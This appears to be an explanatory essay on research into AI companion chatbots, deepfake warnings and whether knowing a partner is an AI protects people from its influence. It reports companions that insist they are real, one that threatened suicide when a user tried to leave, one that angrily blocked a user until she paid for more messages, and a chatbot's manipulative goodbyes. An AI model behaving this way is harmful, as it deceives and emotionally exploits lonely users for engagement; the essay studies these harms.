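Manipulation is also easier to notice when reading an exchange than when taking part in one, and the researchers did not ask the people who had stayed with Jessie whether they felt manipulated. Some clearly did, because participants on Reddit called the chatbot clingy and possessive, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

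### Companions that insist they are real

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe companions that contradict what their users know. They interviewed 16 young adults, apparently the same people as in their study of AI romances, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion told her that she didn't need to believe in its existence, because it was "simply the truth". Another asked hers whether he would recognise her if he came into the real world. He said he would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me".

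It is unclear what such a companion is claiming when it says it is real. The program does exist, and Keeling and Street would add that its character may have beliefs and desires. But the second woman took her companion's answer as evidence of love, which is a much larger claim. Disclosure rules barely address this problem. Washington's law forbids a companion to claim that it is human, but the companion can still insist that it is real. New York's ban on suggesting that a companion is alive comes closer, but it covers only minors.

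Other companions moved people without denying that they were artificial. One man sent his companion photos of the terrible meals at his workplace, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He was deeply moved, even though, as he said, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself." A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo of the place, and he recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant where he said he had eaten with colleagues on a business trip. She found the restaurant and, though she knew the business trip was invented, for that moment she no longer felt lonely. Neither user seems to have acted against their own interests, so these cases look more like make-believe than manipulation.

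The same techniques did harm in other relationships. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened to kill itself. She said "it's not a real person", but the threat still frightened her and has put her off trying another AI relationship. Another woman's companion would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

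Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They write that companions "are designed to" hold on to their users, but interviews and chat excerpts can't establish what a company intended. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that a user had based on a mentally ill man in a book, and several participants used general assistants such as ChatGPT. A plea can exploit someone's kindness even if nobody planned it, but an intent disclosure would then have no intent to reveal.

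### The illusion of invulnerability

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, "No one should feel like they're immune to this." Many people do feel immune to attempts to influence them, and psychologists studied this feeling long before companion apps existed.

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to resist adverts that rely on sham experts, such as an actor dressed as a stockbroker. In one experiment, some people only learned about the trick, while others first judged an advert and then learned that it had fooled them. The second group was the most resistant to later adverts of this kind, probably because people who only hear about a trick assume that it works on somebody else.

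*Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (2011) describes a similar result for adverts that misleadingly suggest a product is running out. People who had experienced their own vulnerability to these adverts found them manipulative and unpersuasive. A notice in a companion app is like the lesson that only describes the trick. A user can learn from it that the companion is an AI, and even that it is trying to keep her talking, but the notice doesn't show her that she stayed for forty minutes last night after saying goodbye.

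A related pattern is the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites research that found the effect for deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people appearing to say or do things they never did. It also cites evidence that people overrate their ability to tell deepfakes from real videos.

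The third-person effect shows that people misjudge either their own susceptibility to influence or other people's, but it doesn't show which. Suppose that, on average, people rate the influence of adverts on themselves at 3 out of 10 and on everyone else at 5. Both averages can't be right, because everyone else is made up of the same people. The true figure might be 5, in which case they underestimate their own susceptibility, or it might be 3, in which case they judge themselves correctly and overestimate other people's. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much the adverts changed them.

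### Warned viewers and deepfake videos

People who use AI companions usually know they are talking to an AI, so research on people who know that a video is fake is closer to their situation than research on spotting fakes.

In two of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, people watched a fictional local official apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Some viewers first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". All viewers then said whether they thought the person was guilty, and why. The table shows the share who said yes and relied at least partly on the video.

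| Viewers | Bribe, first experiment | Bribe, second experiment | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in place of the confession | 12% | 10% | not tested |
| Saw the deepfake with no warning | not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Saw the deepfake after the specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Read a warning and agreed the video was fake | 54% | 45% | 50% |

(In the second experiment, the last row includes people who read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.)

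The warning did protect people. In the second experiment, the deepfake without a warning raised the share by 76 percentage points over the noisy version, and the specific warning removed about half of that increase. But roughly half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still used it to convict the person in it. These groups were small, with 30 to 52 people in each.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that some viewers may have judged Carter's guilt within the story, as they would call Macbeth guilty while knowing the play is fiction. Carter exists only in the story, and viewers had almost no information about him beyond the video. Their written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but viewers who answer from within the story may not say so.

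In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A warning lowered viewers' belief in the politician's guilt, but they still believed in it more than people who had read only the briefing. Some of this remaining belief may be reasonable, since the warning said that the content was "likely to be false". A viewer who thinks there is a one in five chance that the witness is genuine should suspect the politician a little more than before seeing the deepfake.

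Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to think the videos were real but did not repair their feelings about the politicians. The bad feeling had largely faded within a week, but it may not fade in the same way for users of AI companions, who rarely go a week without new messages.

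In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the people in the table cited the video as a reason for their verdict, so they knew they were relying on it. They failed to discount the video, but none of this shows that warned viewers wrongly believed they had discounted it.

### Three claims about false confidence

Anyone who infers from such results that knowing about the AI gives users a false sense of security is combining three claims, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

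There is strong evidence that an AI can still influence people who know it is an AI. The two experiments with Jessie randomly assigned more than 2,300 people to different replies. In the UK persuasion trial, a chatbot changed people's opinions even though nearly all of them knew it was an AI.

Only indirect evidence supports the claim that informed users underestimate this influence. The claim is consistent with psychologists' findings about adverts and with the responses of the participants who denied ever being polite to a computer. But no published study seems to have measured both how much an AI companion influenced people and how much they thought it had. In the UK trial, people tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and they may have been quite accurate about how far it succeeded.

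Nobody appears to have tested whether knowing that an AI is artificial causes people to underestimate its influence. It could, because someone who takes comfort in the thought that "it's only a program" may stop watching for pressure that she would notice in a needy friend. The clearest reason for doubt is that people also feel immune to adverts, which are made by humans and easily recognised as adverts. If users of AI companions turned out to be equally overconfident, the cause might be people's ordinary high opinion of themselves. The AI label in the UK trial also left perceived manipulation unchanged, though most people already knew they were dealing with an AI.

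### How to test whether knowledge breeds overconfidence

Researchers could repeat the experiment with Jessie but tell half of the participants that they are chatting with a person. Those who got a manipulative goodbye would then estimate how many seconds longer it had kept them. For each half,

unnoticed influence = (average time after the manipulative goodbye − average time after the plain one) − average extra time that people think the manipulative goodbye added

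The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What people believed about their partner | Extra seconds they stayed | Extra seconds they thought it added | Unnoticed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| AI | 80 | 10 | 70 |

In this example, knowing that the partner is an AI cuts the manipulative goodbye's effect by a third but more than doubles the influence that people fail to notice. People who say that this knowledge protects users and people who say that it gives them false confidence would both be right. If the unnoticed influence were 30 seconds in both groups, people would still underestimate the goodbye's effect, but not because they knew the partner was an AI.

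The researchers would have to tell everyone the truth afterwards, and could use that conversation for a second test. They could show half the participants how long they had stayed after saying goodbye, and give the other half only a general warning about such tactics. Sagarin and colleagues did something similar when they showed people the advert that had fooled them. A week later, everyone would chat with an openly artificial companion and try to leave again. If the people who had seen their own figures left sooner than the others, companion apps could show users similar figures, since they already record when a user says goodnight and when she stops typing.
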